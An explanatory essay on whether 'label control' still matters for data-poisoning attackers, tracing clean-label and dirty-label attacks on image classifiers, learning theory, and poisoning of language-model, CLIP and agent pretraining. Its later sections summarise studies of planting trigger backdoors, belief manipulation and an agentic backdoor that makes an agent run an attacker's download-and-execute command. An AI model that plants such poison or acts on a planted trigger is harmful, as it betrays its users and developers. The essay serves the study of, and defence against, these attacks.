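# Label Control as an Attacker Capability in Self-Supervised Training

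## What is label control, and why was it treated as a separate power?

Data poisoning means changing a machine-learning model's behaviour by inserting or altering examples in its training data. In supervised learning, each example consists of content, such as a photograph, and a label, which is the output the model should give for that content. Label control is the power to choose an example's label, as distinct from the power to write its content. Researchers have classified poisoning attackers by this power for years, and the US standards agency NIST lists its absence as a "label limit" on what an attacker can do. Much modern training has no separate label, because the training procedure computes the target from the content. Whether the distinction is still useful there depends on what label control gave attackers in supervised learning, which is easiest to see in image classification.

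### Three attackers on one classifier

CIFAR-10 is a standard research dataset of 50,000 small training images, with 5,000 in each of ten classes, including frogs, birds, dogs and airplanes. A developer trains a classifier on it by feeding each image to a neural network, which predicts a class, and then adjusting the network's weights to move the prediction towards the image's label. Suppose someone else controls a small share of the examples.

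A label-flipping attacker changes some of the labels in a training set but leaves the pictures unchanged, for example by labeling some frogs as airplanes. The damage depends on which labels the attacker changes. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (Qiu, 2022) describes an attack on a simple linear classifier in which Paudice and colleagues use a greedy search to pick the examples whose flipped labels most increase the error on a separate validation set.

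A dirty-label attacker changes both pictures and their labels. For example, they paste a small pattern into the corner of a few training pictures of frogs, dogs and trucks, and relabel them all as birds. The pattern is the one thing these pictures share, so the network learns to answer "bird" when it is present. This poisoning creates a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger, here the pattern, is in the input. The classifier works as well as before on ordinary pictures, so a test on held-out data doesn't reveal the backdoor. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, described such networks as a risk for customers who outsource their training. Their attacker ran the whole training process, including the labelling, so there was little reason to consider label control separately. It became important to do so when later researchers gave the attacker only a share of the data.

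An image-only attacker can change only pixels, so a picture of a frog enters the training set labeled as a frog. The attacker may want to plant a backdoor, or may want the trained network to misclassify one particular picture, such as a certain airplane that it should take for a frog, without altering that picture. Either way, they have to achieve the effect of a false label using correctly labeled images.

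### Who supplies the label, and who checks it

Content and labels often come from different people. A company may scrape pictures from the web and pay annotators to sort them. The maker of a malware detector may collect programs from anywhere and label them using third-party antivirus tools. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, objected that most earlier work assumed the attacker had some control over labelling, which left out these cases. Their attacker only has to put a picture online and wait for a scraper to collect it or, to poison a spam filter, email people inside the organisation that trains it.

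With label control, the same job would be almost trivial. To make a network classify a particular picture of an airplane as a frog, the attacker could add that picture to the training set with the label "frog" and let the network memorise it. Shafahi and colleagues mention this attack but set it aside, because a reviewer labelling the picture by eye would write "airplane".

Label control was also treated as a separate power because people can see a wrong label. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) hid 100 dirty-label poisons among 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. They then trained a plain classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank the whole set by how badly each label fitted its image. The 300 worst fits, 0.6% of the data, included about 20 of the poisons, which were plainly mislabelled. Wrong labels can be just as visible in text. In *Strategic Sample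 Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) give the example of a tweet full of hate speech labelled "no hate speech".

### Two meanings of "clean label"

When an attacker can alter only the images, researchers call the attack clean-label. From the start, the term has meant both that the attacker cannot set labels and that the labels look right to a human. Shafahi and colleagues, who introduced the term, gave both meanings in one sentence, saying that the attack needs no control over labelling and that the poisoned images look correctly labelled to an expert.

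Later authors tend to emphasise either the attacker's access to labels or how the poisons look. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), Zhu, Huang and colleagues treat access as the critical difference from other poisoning, because the scraped poisons have to work even though human labellers will categorise them properly. *Narcissus* (2022), which presents a clean-label backdoor, defines "clean-label" by appearance, as a way to get past human inspection. A survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), sorts attacks by whether the poisons are deliberately mislabelled or keep "seemingly correct" labels, which does not specify whether the attacker could have set those labels.

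Labels can look clean even when the attacker has full control over them. The attacker in Turner and colleagues' paper may inject any pair of image and label, but uses only examples that look correctly labelled to a human, so that the attack survives inspection. Turner and colleagues call such an attack label-consistent.

Qiu's survey illustrates the resulting confusion. It sorts attacks into three groups: label flipping, watermarking (blending a target picture into training pictures) and clean-label, which it describes as using perturbations that human experts cannot see. But watermarking needs no label control either, as Qiu notes, and the survey puts Shafahi and colleagues' attack under watermarking, even though their paper introduced the term "clean-label".

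Neither meaning implies that the sample is unmodified. In every image attack of this kind described here, the attacker has altered the picture, and people often fail to notice. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, report an earlier inspection study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisons that changed content and left the label intact. In text, the change can be plainly visible. Kirci and Gursoy test backdoors that insert the sentence "I watched this movie" or rewrite the text in Biblical style, and the label remains correct in both cases.

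In image classification, confusing an attacker's access to labels with how the poisoned examples look does little harm. The annotator who assigns a label and the inspector who later checks it both judge by how the picture looks, so a poison that gets past one will usually get past the other. When a program assigns the labels, or nobody does, an example's appearance no longer shows whether the attacker needed access to the labels.

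Narrowly defined, label control in the access sense is the power to give content a label that an honest labeller would not give it. An attacker without this power can still strongly influence the label. Shafahi and colleagues keep each altered picture close to the original frog so that an annotator will label it "frog", which is the label the attacker wants. But the attacker cannot attach that label to a picture that looks like an airplane.

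### What losing the label cost attackers

The first results suggested that an attacker loses little by giving up control of the labels. Shafahi and colleagues began with transfer learning, in which a developer takes a network that someone has already trained, freezes it, and trains only a new final layer. Their method, feature collision, slightly alters a picture from one class so that a person still sees that class, but the frozen network represents the picture almost exactly as it represents the target. When the developer trains the final layer to put the poison in its labelled class, the decision boundary shifts and the target ends up in that class too. On a task of telling dogs from fish, with about 1,800 training images, a single poison succeeded in all 1,099 trials, and average accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. Shafahi and colleagues warn that the perfect score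 is partly due to the set-up, because the final layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training examples and so was bound to fit the poison.

When the developer trains all the layers, a single poisoned image no longer works. The early layers adjust until the network represents the altered frog as a frog again, while its representation of the airplane stays the same. Shafahi and colleagues instead blended a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into each of about 50 different pictures. On CIFAR-10, this made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. The developer still started from pretrained weights and trained for only ten more passes over the data, so the result is weak evidence about networks trained from scratch.

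Zhu and colleagues dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the victim's network, and reached success rates above 50% with 1% of the training set poisoned. A year later, *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) showed that poisoning could also work against networks trained from scratch. The attacker simulates the victim's training on 24 networks at different stages, looks two training steps ahead, and adjusts the poisons so that those steps push the network towards the desired mistake. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, which is 500 images, the attack succeeded in 40–90% of cases, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Feature collision never succeeded in the same test, at any number of poisons tried. Fine-tuning a pretrained network was easier to attack, and about 25 poisons were enough for *MetaPoison* to succeed every time.

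An attacker who could not change labels therefore needed hundreds of carefully computed pictures to cause a targeted mistake, instead of one mislabelled picture, and the result was less certain. The comparison is loose because Shafahi and colleagues argued that the one-picture attack would work but did not test it. Still, it would very likely work against a network that memorises its training data.

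The comparison is firmer for backdoors because Turner and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on the same data. The dirty-label attack needed about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set. They then added the same trigger only to images that already belonged to the target class. With 1,250 such images, a quarter of the class, the attack exceeded 50% success for only one of the ten classes. This attack was weaker because the network can learn the label "bird" from the bird in the picture, so training does little to link that label to a pattern in the corner.

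To weaken the other evidence, they perturbed each bird image slightly before adding the trigger, so that a person still saw a bird but a classifier struggled to recognize it. With a fully visible trigger, 75 images were then enough to push the attack's success rate past 50% for half of the classes, but they needed at least 300 when they made the trigger fainter so that the images would look harmless. Kirci and Gursoy exploit the same weakness without perturbing anything, by putting their triggers into texts that are already hard for a stand-in model to classify.

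For several years the common view, as summarized in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), was that clean-label backdoors need a higher poisoning rate and still succeed less often. More recent work has narrowed the gap considerably. *Narcissus* reports a working attack that poisons 0.05% of the training set. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Checkerboard*, using a faint pattern across the whole picture that changes each pixel by at most 10 steps out of 255. Their attack reached 95.72% success with twenty correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images and 74.41% with one. They also re-ran nine earlier clean-label attacks under the same limits, and five of them, including *Narcissus*, stayed below 1%. This shows how much success rates depend on how many images the attacker may poison and how much each image may be changed.

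The work of Yang and colleagues shows that a backdoor attack with correct labels does not always need many poisoned images, but it does not show that the label no longer matters to an attacker. They compared their attack with other clean-label attacks and ran no dirty-label attack under the same conditions, so their 20 images cannot be compared directly with the 75 of Turner and colleagues. Yang and colleagues' own results also vary widely. On a set of larger images from 100 classes, they poisoned 520 images, 40% of the target class, for about 84% success. Against one transformer network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned images gave only 36% success.

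### The same split in learning theory

Learning theorists had made related distinctions well before anyone attacked a deep network. In their standard model, an unknown rule gives every input its correct label. A learner sees labelled inputs from a fixed distribution and looks for a hypothesis that errs with probability at most ε on new inputs. Noise models differ in who may tamper with the examples and how.

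In Angluin and Laird's random classification noise model, each label flips independently with probability η, and nothing else changes. The flips are random, so the model has no adversary, but like a label-flipping attacker, the noise changes only the labels. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* explains that at η = 1/2 every label is a coin toss and learning is impossible. Below 1/2, the noise averages out. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy as long as η stays a fixed distance below 1/2.

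*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, by Kearns and Li, analyses an adversary who can choose any input as well as any label. Each example is honest with probability 1 − η and otherwise comes from the adversary, who has unlimited computing power and knows everything the learner has computed so far. The tolerable rate of such errors is sharply lower. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* describes it as well known that no nontrivial class of rules can be learned to error ε once η reaches ε/(1 + ε), however many examples the learner collects.

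A small example shows where that figure comes from. Suppose two candidate rules disagree on a single input, which appears with probability ε. The adversary uses every turn to present that input with the wrong label. Honest copies then arrive at rate (1 − η)ε and false ones at rate η. These rates are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε), and the learner then sees each label on that input half of the time, whichever rule is true, so more data cannot reveal the right one. If the learner commits to one answer, its error is ε under one of the two rules. If it tosses a coin each time, its expected error is ε/2. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that this halving holds in general: the best achievable error is ½ · η/(1 − η) with randomised hypotheses and η/(1 − η) without them. One malicious example in a hundred therefore leaves a minimum error of about 1%, or half that for a learner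 that randomises, whereas randomly flipping 40% of the labels leaves no such minimum.

Those two models differ in more than the label, because the malicious adversary chooses the errors that occur at random in the other model, and it also writes inputs. The gap between them therefore does not measure the value of label control. But in the small case, the adversary puts a false label on ordinary content, and the argument fails without that false label.

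*Robust Learning under Clean-Label Attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who can add training examples only if their labels agree with the true rule. The attacker knows that rule, the training set and the test input it wants the learner to get wrong. An input is attackable if some set of correctly labeled additions makes the learner err on it, and the attackable rate is the probability of drawing such an input. This rate is at least the learner's ordinary error rate, because the attacker may also add nothing.

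Correctly labelled examples can still cause errors under these terms. If a learner copies the label of the nearest training example, an attacker can make it misclassify a positive test input near the boundary by adding one correctly labelled negative just across the boundary, closer to the input than any positive training example. "Clean" here means that the label is true. This is stricter than either meaning in the experimental papers, because the attack model has no annotator who could have assigned the label and no inspector whom the label must satisfy.

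## What takes the place of the label in self-supervised training?

A supervised training example is a pair (x, y), where x is the content and y is the label. Training reduces a loss, a number that grows as the model's output for x gets further from y. A clean-label condition requires that y = h(x), where h maps each input to its true label. On CIFAR-10, this condition leaves an attacker only one of the ten labels for each picture.

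Self-supervised training starts from x alone. A program derives an input c(x) and a target t(x) from it, and the loss compares the model's output for c(x) with t(x). The labels are "already present in the data itself", as Stack Overflow's *How self-supervised learning revolutionized natural language processing and gen AI* (2025) explains, so nobody has to annotate it. The program t takes the place of the honest labeller and applies the same procedure to an attacker's content as to anyone else's. Every example therefore meets the clean-label condition, and barring an attacker from setting labels doesn't reduce what they can do.

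*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes a poisoned example as the result of two functions, one that changes the content and one that changes the label. When the label is part of the content, the second function has nothing separate to change. The review, which covers 65 papers, acknowledges that terms from the classification literature do not fully fit generative models, but it keeps the two functions.

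The attacker's power depends on which combinations of input and target they can produce by writing content, so an empty condition does not by itself make them powerful. These combinations vary between training objectives. For each objective, it helps to ask who writes the input, who writes the target, and who pairs them.

### Next-token prediction

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the loss is

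L = −[ log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) ]

Here p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gives to the actual token at position i, based on all the tokens before it. A probability of 1/2 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a probability of 1/100 adds 4.6. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (Boué, 2025) describes the targets as the input shifted by one place. A text of n tokens yields n − 1 terms, because the first token has nothing before it. Developers can make the first token a target too by putting a start marker before it, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains.

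*k-Neighbor Based Curriculum Sampling for Sequence Prediction* (2021) points out that each position is a small classification problem in which every word in the vocabulary is a candidate label. The document supplies the correct label. If each word is a token, the sentence "The museum opens at nine daily" gives five training pairs. The last column shows what happens to each pair if someone changes "opens" to "closes".

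| Context | Target | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The | museum | none |
| The museum | opens | the target becomes "closes" |
| The museum opens | at | the context changes |
| The museum opens at | nine | the context changes |
| The museum opens at nine | daily | the context changes |

Editing token k in a text of n tokens changes one target and the contexts of the n − k later targets, except that editing the first token changes no target unless there is a start marker. A single edit to a text can therefore change both the input and the target, whereas changing an image and changing its label are separate acts in image classification.

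During training, the model predicts each word from the document's own preceding words, even where it would have predicted different ones. Developers call this teacher forcing, and *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) defines it as the training-time form of next-token prediction. Whoever writes a document therefore writes both the input and the target, and pairs them by putting one after the other.

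Anyone who writes training text can make any token follow any context, just as a dirty-label attacker on an image classifier can pair any image with any label. The writer can even include a conventional class label in the text. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show how a language model can classify sentiment by comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" after the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:". Anyone can publish a page on which that sentence ends in "negative", which creates a mislabelled example whose label is part of the page's ordinary content.

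*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that minimising the next-token loss is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the training documents. Adding a document therefore pushes the model to give that exact text a higher probability. The rest of the training data may push the other way, so we cannot infer how many documents an attacker would need just from their freedom to write any pair.

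### Masked-token prediction

Some language models learn by filling gaps. Jurafsky and Martin describe how developers train models such as BERT to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. If M is the set of hidden positions, the loss is

L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | the text with the positions in M hidden), summed over every i in M

If the trainer hides "nine", the model reads "The museum opens at ___ daily" and is trained to give the target, "nine", a high probability. Whoever wrote the sentence still wrote both the input and the target, and paired them by putting them in the same sentence. But the trainer's program chooses which words become targets, usually at random.

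The effect of an edit therefore depends on the draw. If the draw hides the edited word, the edit changes a target. If the word stays visible, the edit changes the context of every hidden word in the passage, including earlier ones. An attacker can't choose which words the draw hides, but repeated passes or several copies of the text make it likely that a particular word will be a target at some point. The attacker can still combine any surrounding text with any missing word.

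Developers often turn these models into classifiers by training them further on labelled text. At that stage the labels are again separate from the text, and someone other than the author of the pretraining text may control them.

### Two views of one picture

Contrastive training on images needs no words. The trainer takes a batch of pictures and makes two altered copies of each, called views, by random cropping and similar changes, known as augmentations. The network turns every view into a list of numbers called an embedding. For a view with embedding z, whose partner from the same picture has embedding z⁺, the usual loss, InfoNCE, is

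L = −log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(z, zₖ)/τ) ]

The function sim measures how similar two embeddings are, usually by the angle between them. The denominator sums over the embeddings zₖ of the partner and of the views of the other pictures in the batch. The temperature τ is positive, and a smaller τ makes differences in similarity count for more. When the view is much more similar to its partner than to the views of other pictures, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to zero. The trainer averages this loss over all views.

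The photographer supplies the pixels behind both views, but the trainer's code makes the views and pairs them because they came from the same picture. The target z⁺ is an output of the network, so it changes as the network learns. Some related methods, such as BYOL, pull the two views together without pushing other pictures away, as Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) explain in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*.

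This loss uses no class names, so the clean-label condition doesn't restrict the attacker, just as it doesn't for text. But an attacker who supplies pictures gains much less from this than one who supplies text. They cannot state that a frog is an airplane or make the trainer pair a picture of one with a picture of the other. At most, they can put both in one picture and hope that a random crop separates them. Class names enter later, when a developer uses labelled pictures to train a classifier on the finished embeddings. The attacker in Saha and colleagues' study only releases pictures on the web and does not alter those labels.

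Other self-supervised methods give the author no control over the target. The older method RotNet rotates each picture and trains the network to predict the angle. The trainer chooses the angle, and the choice does not depend on the picture. Saha and colleagues found that their targeted backdoor did not work against RotNet, but also that RotNet's embeddings gave much lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. The author may therefore write every target or none, depending on the self-supervised method.

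### Pictures with captions

CLIP, a widely used model that relates pictures to text, learns from pictures and captions collected from the web. It has one network for pictures and another for text, and both produce embeddings in the same space. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, give its loss for a batch of N pairs, which can be written as

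L = −(1/2N) Σⱼ [ log( exp(uⱼ·vⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(uⱼ·vₖ/τ) ) + log( exp(uⱼ·vⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(uₖ·vⱼ/τ) ) ]

Here uⱼ is the embedding of picture j and vⱼ is the embedding of its caption. Both have length 1, so the product uⱼ·vⱼ measures their similarity. The indices j and k run from 1 to N, and τ is again a temperature, which CLIP learns during training. The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption among all N captions in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right picture among all N pictures. If every caption were equally similar to every picture, the loss would be log N, or about 6.9 for a batch of 1,024.

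This loss is InfoNCE applied in both directions, but the pairs come from a different source. A photographer makes the picture, someone writes the caption, and a web page puts them together, and the trainer accepts that pairing. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) stresses that no human reviews the scraped pairs before training.

One person may do all three jobs, and an attacker who runs a web page can put any caption under any picture. But different people can also do them. Many of these datasets are lists of links to pictures, and an attacker can buy an expired domain that such a list still points to. Han and colleagues cite a finding that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large set of captioned pictures, in this way. If the list stores the captions, the buyer can replace the pictures but not the text, which puts them in nearly the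 same position as an image-only attacker on a classifier. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) also apply the classifier term "clean-label" to attacks on CLIP in which the attacker alters a picture whose caption already names the desired class and leaves the caption alone.

Even full control of how pictures and captions are paired gives an attacker less power than control of a class label. A classifier can fit a mislabelled picture only by changing its output for that picture, because the label is fixed. Carlini and Terzis point out that CLIP can reduce its loss on a false pair by moving the picture's embedding towards the caption's, the caption's towards the picture's, or both. The attacker wants the picture's embedding to move, but a single false pair doesn't guarantee this.

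### What the trainer still decides

In language-model training, the trainer can also weaken the author's control over the target by choosing which documents to use and which positions count towards the loss. An excluded document supplies no targets. Raschka's *Next token prediction* describes the loss as an average over "every included position". When training a model on questions and answers, the trainer can count only the answer's tokens, as in the formula in *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026). The words of the question then affect the model only as context.

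A trainer can also replace part of the context. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) describes teacherless training, in which the model predicts each token of a response after the trainer has replaced the earlier ones with meaningless dummies. The targets are still the author's words, but the model predicts each one without seeing the author's words just before it.

Distillation replaces the target itself. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) explains that a second model, called the teacher, reads the same text and produces a probability for every possible next token. The model being trained, called the student, learns from these probabilities instead of the document's actual next token. If a poisoned page contains the sentence "The museum opens at ten" and the teacher gives most of its probability to "nine", the student learns to predict mostly "nine". The false "ten" is still part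 of the context for later tokens. Trainers can also combine the distillation loss with the ordinary one, which leaves the page's author some influence over the target.

For image-text training, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman propose RoCLIP, a method that lets the trainer, rather than the web page, choose some of the pairings. The trainer regularly replaces each picture's caption with the most similar one from a random pool.

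Under the next-token formula, the text a model reads and the text it predicts can also come from different people. In machine translation, the model reads an English sentence and predicts the French one token by token. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) prepares the French targets with the same one-place shift that it uses for ordinary language modelling. But someone paired the French and English sentences, and a pairing can be wrong. Whether there is a separate label depends on where the two parts of the text came from, which the formula does not show.

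### Can a continuation be wrong?

"Clean label" can also mean that the label looks right to a person. This meaning can still apply in self-supervised training, because a reader can find a continuation false or strange. Fendley and colleagues propose measuring how clean an attack is by checking whether a person would have given each poisoned example the same label. For text, one could show people the context and ask whether the next words fit.

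This works only for some contexts. Jurafsky and Martin's examples of what a model can learn from predicting words include "The square root of 4 is" and "The professor said that". The first has one correct continuation in ordinary arithmetic, while the second has many. Most positions in ordinary text are like the second, so there is no h(x) to compare the author's choice with. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* says it is unclear how best to define "clean-label" without a single true rule.

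One could instead require whole documents to be true. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) comes close to this in its example of a company or political party that publishes favourable articles about itself, which it treats as clean unless they are outright lies. This rule would exclude some poisoned text but would not control the individual targets. "One pupil wrote that the square root of 4 is 3" can be true, and it still trains the model to predict "3" after the preceding words.

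## What can an attacker do by writing pretraining text?

An author of pretraining text can make any continuation follow any context, but an attacker's power depends on how much text it takes to change a model. Several groups have measured this by training language models from scratch on data containing a known amount of poisoned text. They added the poisoned text themselves, so their results show its effect on the model but not how easily an outsider could get it into the training set.

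### Four goals with 0.1% of the text

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on 100 billion tokens each. The attacker could add any documents, up to 0.1% of the tokens, but could not choose their position in the training order. The attacker also could not influence the further training that turned the models into chatbots. This training used clean data and had two stages, supervised fine-tuning on example answers followed by direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers with one marked as better.

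They tried four goals, each on separate models, and wrote the poison as conversations between a user and an assistant.

| Attacker's goal | What the poisoned conversations contain | Effect after both stages of clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | a trigger, then random characters | gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
| Context extraction | a prompt with a trigger, then the same prompt repeated | all but the smallest model leak more of their prompts than clean models do under a handcrafted attack |
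| Jailbreaking | a harmful request with a trigger, then an unsafe answer | no measurable rise in unsafe answers |
| Belief manipulation | a comparison, then an answer favouring the attacker's choice | a consistent shift towards that choice, without any trigger |

The gibberish attack is the closest text equivalent of a dirty-label backdoor on images, because it pairs a trigger with a target that no honest writer would supply. Zhang and colleagues considered it their most potent attack and repeated it with less poison. It worked about as well with 0.01% of the tokens as with 0.1%, and still had a clear effect at 0.001%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones.

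The jailbreaking attack failed even though the attacker could write its pairs just as freely. When the trigger was present, the finished chatbots often became incoherent but were not reliably less safe than clean ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complex pattern. An attacker who chooses the pretraining targets is not guaranteed to control what the chatbot says after later training.

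Belief manipulation affects anyone who asks about the subject. Half of the 100 comparisons were between products and half were factual. In the factual comparisons, the attacker always favoured the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. Zhang and colleagues then asked questions that were not in the poison and checked which of two prepared answers the model assigned a higher probability. This test can show a shift in the model's probabilities, but not how often the model would state the falsehood in its own words.

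### A fixed number of documents

A budget of 0.1% grows with the corpus, and for a trillion tokens of training text it is a billion tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs a share of the data or only a fixed number of documents.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio of training text to model size, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that ratio. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

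The attack again aimed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured the perplexity of each model's output, which is high when the text is improbable. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity was more than 50 higher with the trigger than without it, because the text was then noticeably garbled.

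The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack therefore worked on the largest model even though that model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text per poisoned document as the smallest.

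To run tests that took less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a saved point halfway through its training. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied how often a batch (the examples used for one update of the weights) contained poison, from every batch to every fifth, and how much of each poisoned batch was poison, from 10% to 50%. The outcome depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Poisoned examples were less effective individually when packed densely into a batch, possibly because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of successive updates. Souly and colleagues expect the poison in realistic attacks to be spread too thinly for this to matter.

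They also poisoned versions of Pythia taken after about a quarter, half and nearly all of its normal training. With the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update, all three learned the backdoor strongly within four fully poisoned batches. The amount of clean text in their earlier training made little difference.

Souly and colleagues tested only a narrow set of behaviours, and they leave open whether more complex ones need more data. Clean training after the poison slowly weakened the German backdoor, and how quickly depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test realistic safety training, but in a small simulation of it they trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the backdoor almost disappeared. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies only to planting a simple backdoor during pretraining, not to making it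 survive further training.

### Why a rare trigger needs few examples

A simple counting model shows why the size of the corpus may matter so little. It is only an illustration, because neural networks do not learn by keeping counts. Suppose a model estimates the probability of a continuation w after a context c like this:

p(w | c) = (number of times w follows c) / (number of times c occurs)

Let c occur n times in clean text, never followed by w. The attacker adds k documents in which w always follows c. Then

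p(w | c) = k / (n + k)

If c is a trigger that nobody else writes, n is zero and the probability is 1, however much other text the corpus contains. If c is common, the probability depends on the attacker's share of the corpus. For example, if c occurs a million times in clean text, 250 poisoned documents raise the probability from zero to 250/1,000,250, or about 0.025%. To reach one half, the attacker would need a million documents, or two million if the corpus doubled.

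Taken literally, the model implies that one document is enough for a rare trigger, whereas 100 were too few for Souly and colleagues. A more cautious counter would start from a prior guess q for the probability of w, and give that guess the weight of m observations:

p(w | c) = (k + mq) / (n + k + m)

For a new trigger and q close to zero, the probability reaches one half when k is about m. The attacker then needs a minimum number of examples, which still does not depend on the size of the corpus.

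Damage to a model's general quality should depend on the share of poisoned text, because the clean text counteracts it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured how much perplexity on clean text rose relative to matching clean models. The relative increase roughly followed C·ε^a, with C and a fitted to the results. They prove that a would normally be 2 if the loss varied smoothly with ε. The model's error on clean text is flat at its lowest point, so moving the weights by an amount proportional to ε raises that error by only about ε². Halving the poisoned share would then reduce the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. They tentatively attribute this to extreme values in the training process that a smooth theory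 leaves out.

Real models differ from the counting picture in several ways. A counter treats every context separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. In some of Souly and colleagues' runs, phrases that resembled the trigger also made the model switch to German, until further clean training corrected this. The German backdoor also weakened during training on text that never contained the trigger, which would have left a count unchanged. The order of examples doesn't affect a count either, but Pythia learned less from each poisoned example when many were packed into the same batch.

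It is also unclear which contexts to count. Car makers are a common subject, but few pages discuss whether Citroen or Renault is better on rough roads. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned models with short questions and answers that favoured one of two competing companies. They then tested the models on unseen questions, measuring how often a model gave the higher probability to an answer favouring that company.

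Graf and colleagues set the poison as a percentage of the training text, but they trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same percentage meant more poisoned text for a larger model. At 0.01%, their 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its score rose 9.5 percentage points above that of a clean model. At 0.001%, their 709-million-parameter model trained on about 284,000 poisoned tokens, and its score rose 11.1 points, although it had trained on 11 times as much text in total. These results fit better with the effect depending on the amount of poison than on its share of the text, even without a trigger. But the models also differed in size, and the study did not vary the amount of clean text separately. More poison eventually stopped raising the score. At 0.1%, every model gained between 18.6 and 20.7 points, even though the larger models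 trained on more poison.

An attacker who wants to change an answer may therefore need to outweigh only the clean text on that question. Zhang and colleagues' factual comparisons suggest that an attacker can change answers even about well-known facts, but their attacker had 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

### Describing a behaviour instead of demonstrating it

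Most of the poison in these experiments puts the desired output directly after the input that should produce it, much as a labelled example does. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that other kinds of poison sometimes work better. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% were poison. They then trained the models on clean data as agents that carry out tasks by running computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that downloads and executes the attacker's program.

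Hu and colleagues wrote the poison in two forms. Demonstrations were transcripts with the trigger in the user's message and the command in the assistant's reply. Declarations were ordinary-looking documents, such as a note about a routine software change, that mentioned that the trigger calls for the command. One trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, and such a path could appear in a user's own request. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place in material the agent reads.

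The agent had 32 attempts at each prompt, and a prompt counted as a success if the agent issued the command at least once. For the largest model, with the file-path trigger, declarations succeeded on 92.7% of prompts and demonstrations on 3.2%. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and zero. Agents almost never issued the command without the trigger. File paths that had not appeared in the poison worked as well as those that had, which would not happen if the model only counted exact phrases.

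Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a way of replying, which later training can overwrite, while a declaration teaches something more like a fact, which later training leaves in place. They did not test this explanation directly. Still, the result suggests that a writer can do more than pair an input with a false target. The writer can also describe a rule in prose, and the model may then apply it in a format that did not appear in the poisoned text.

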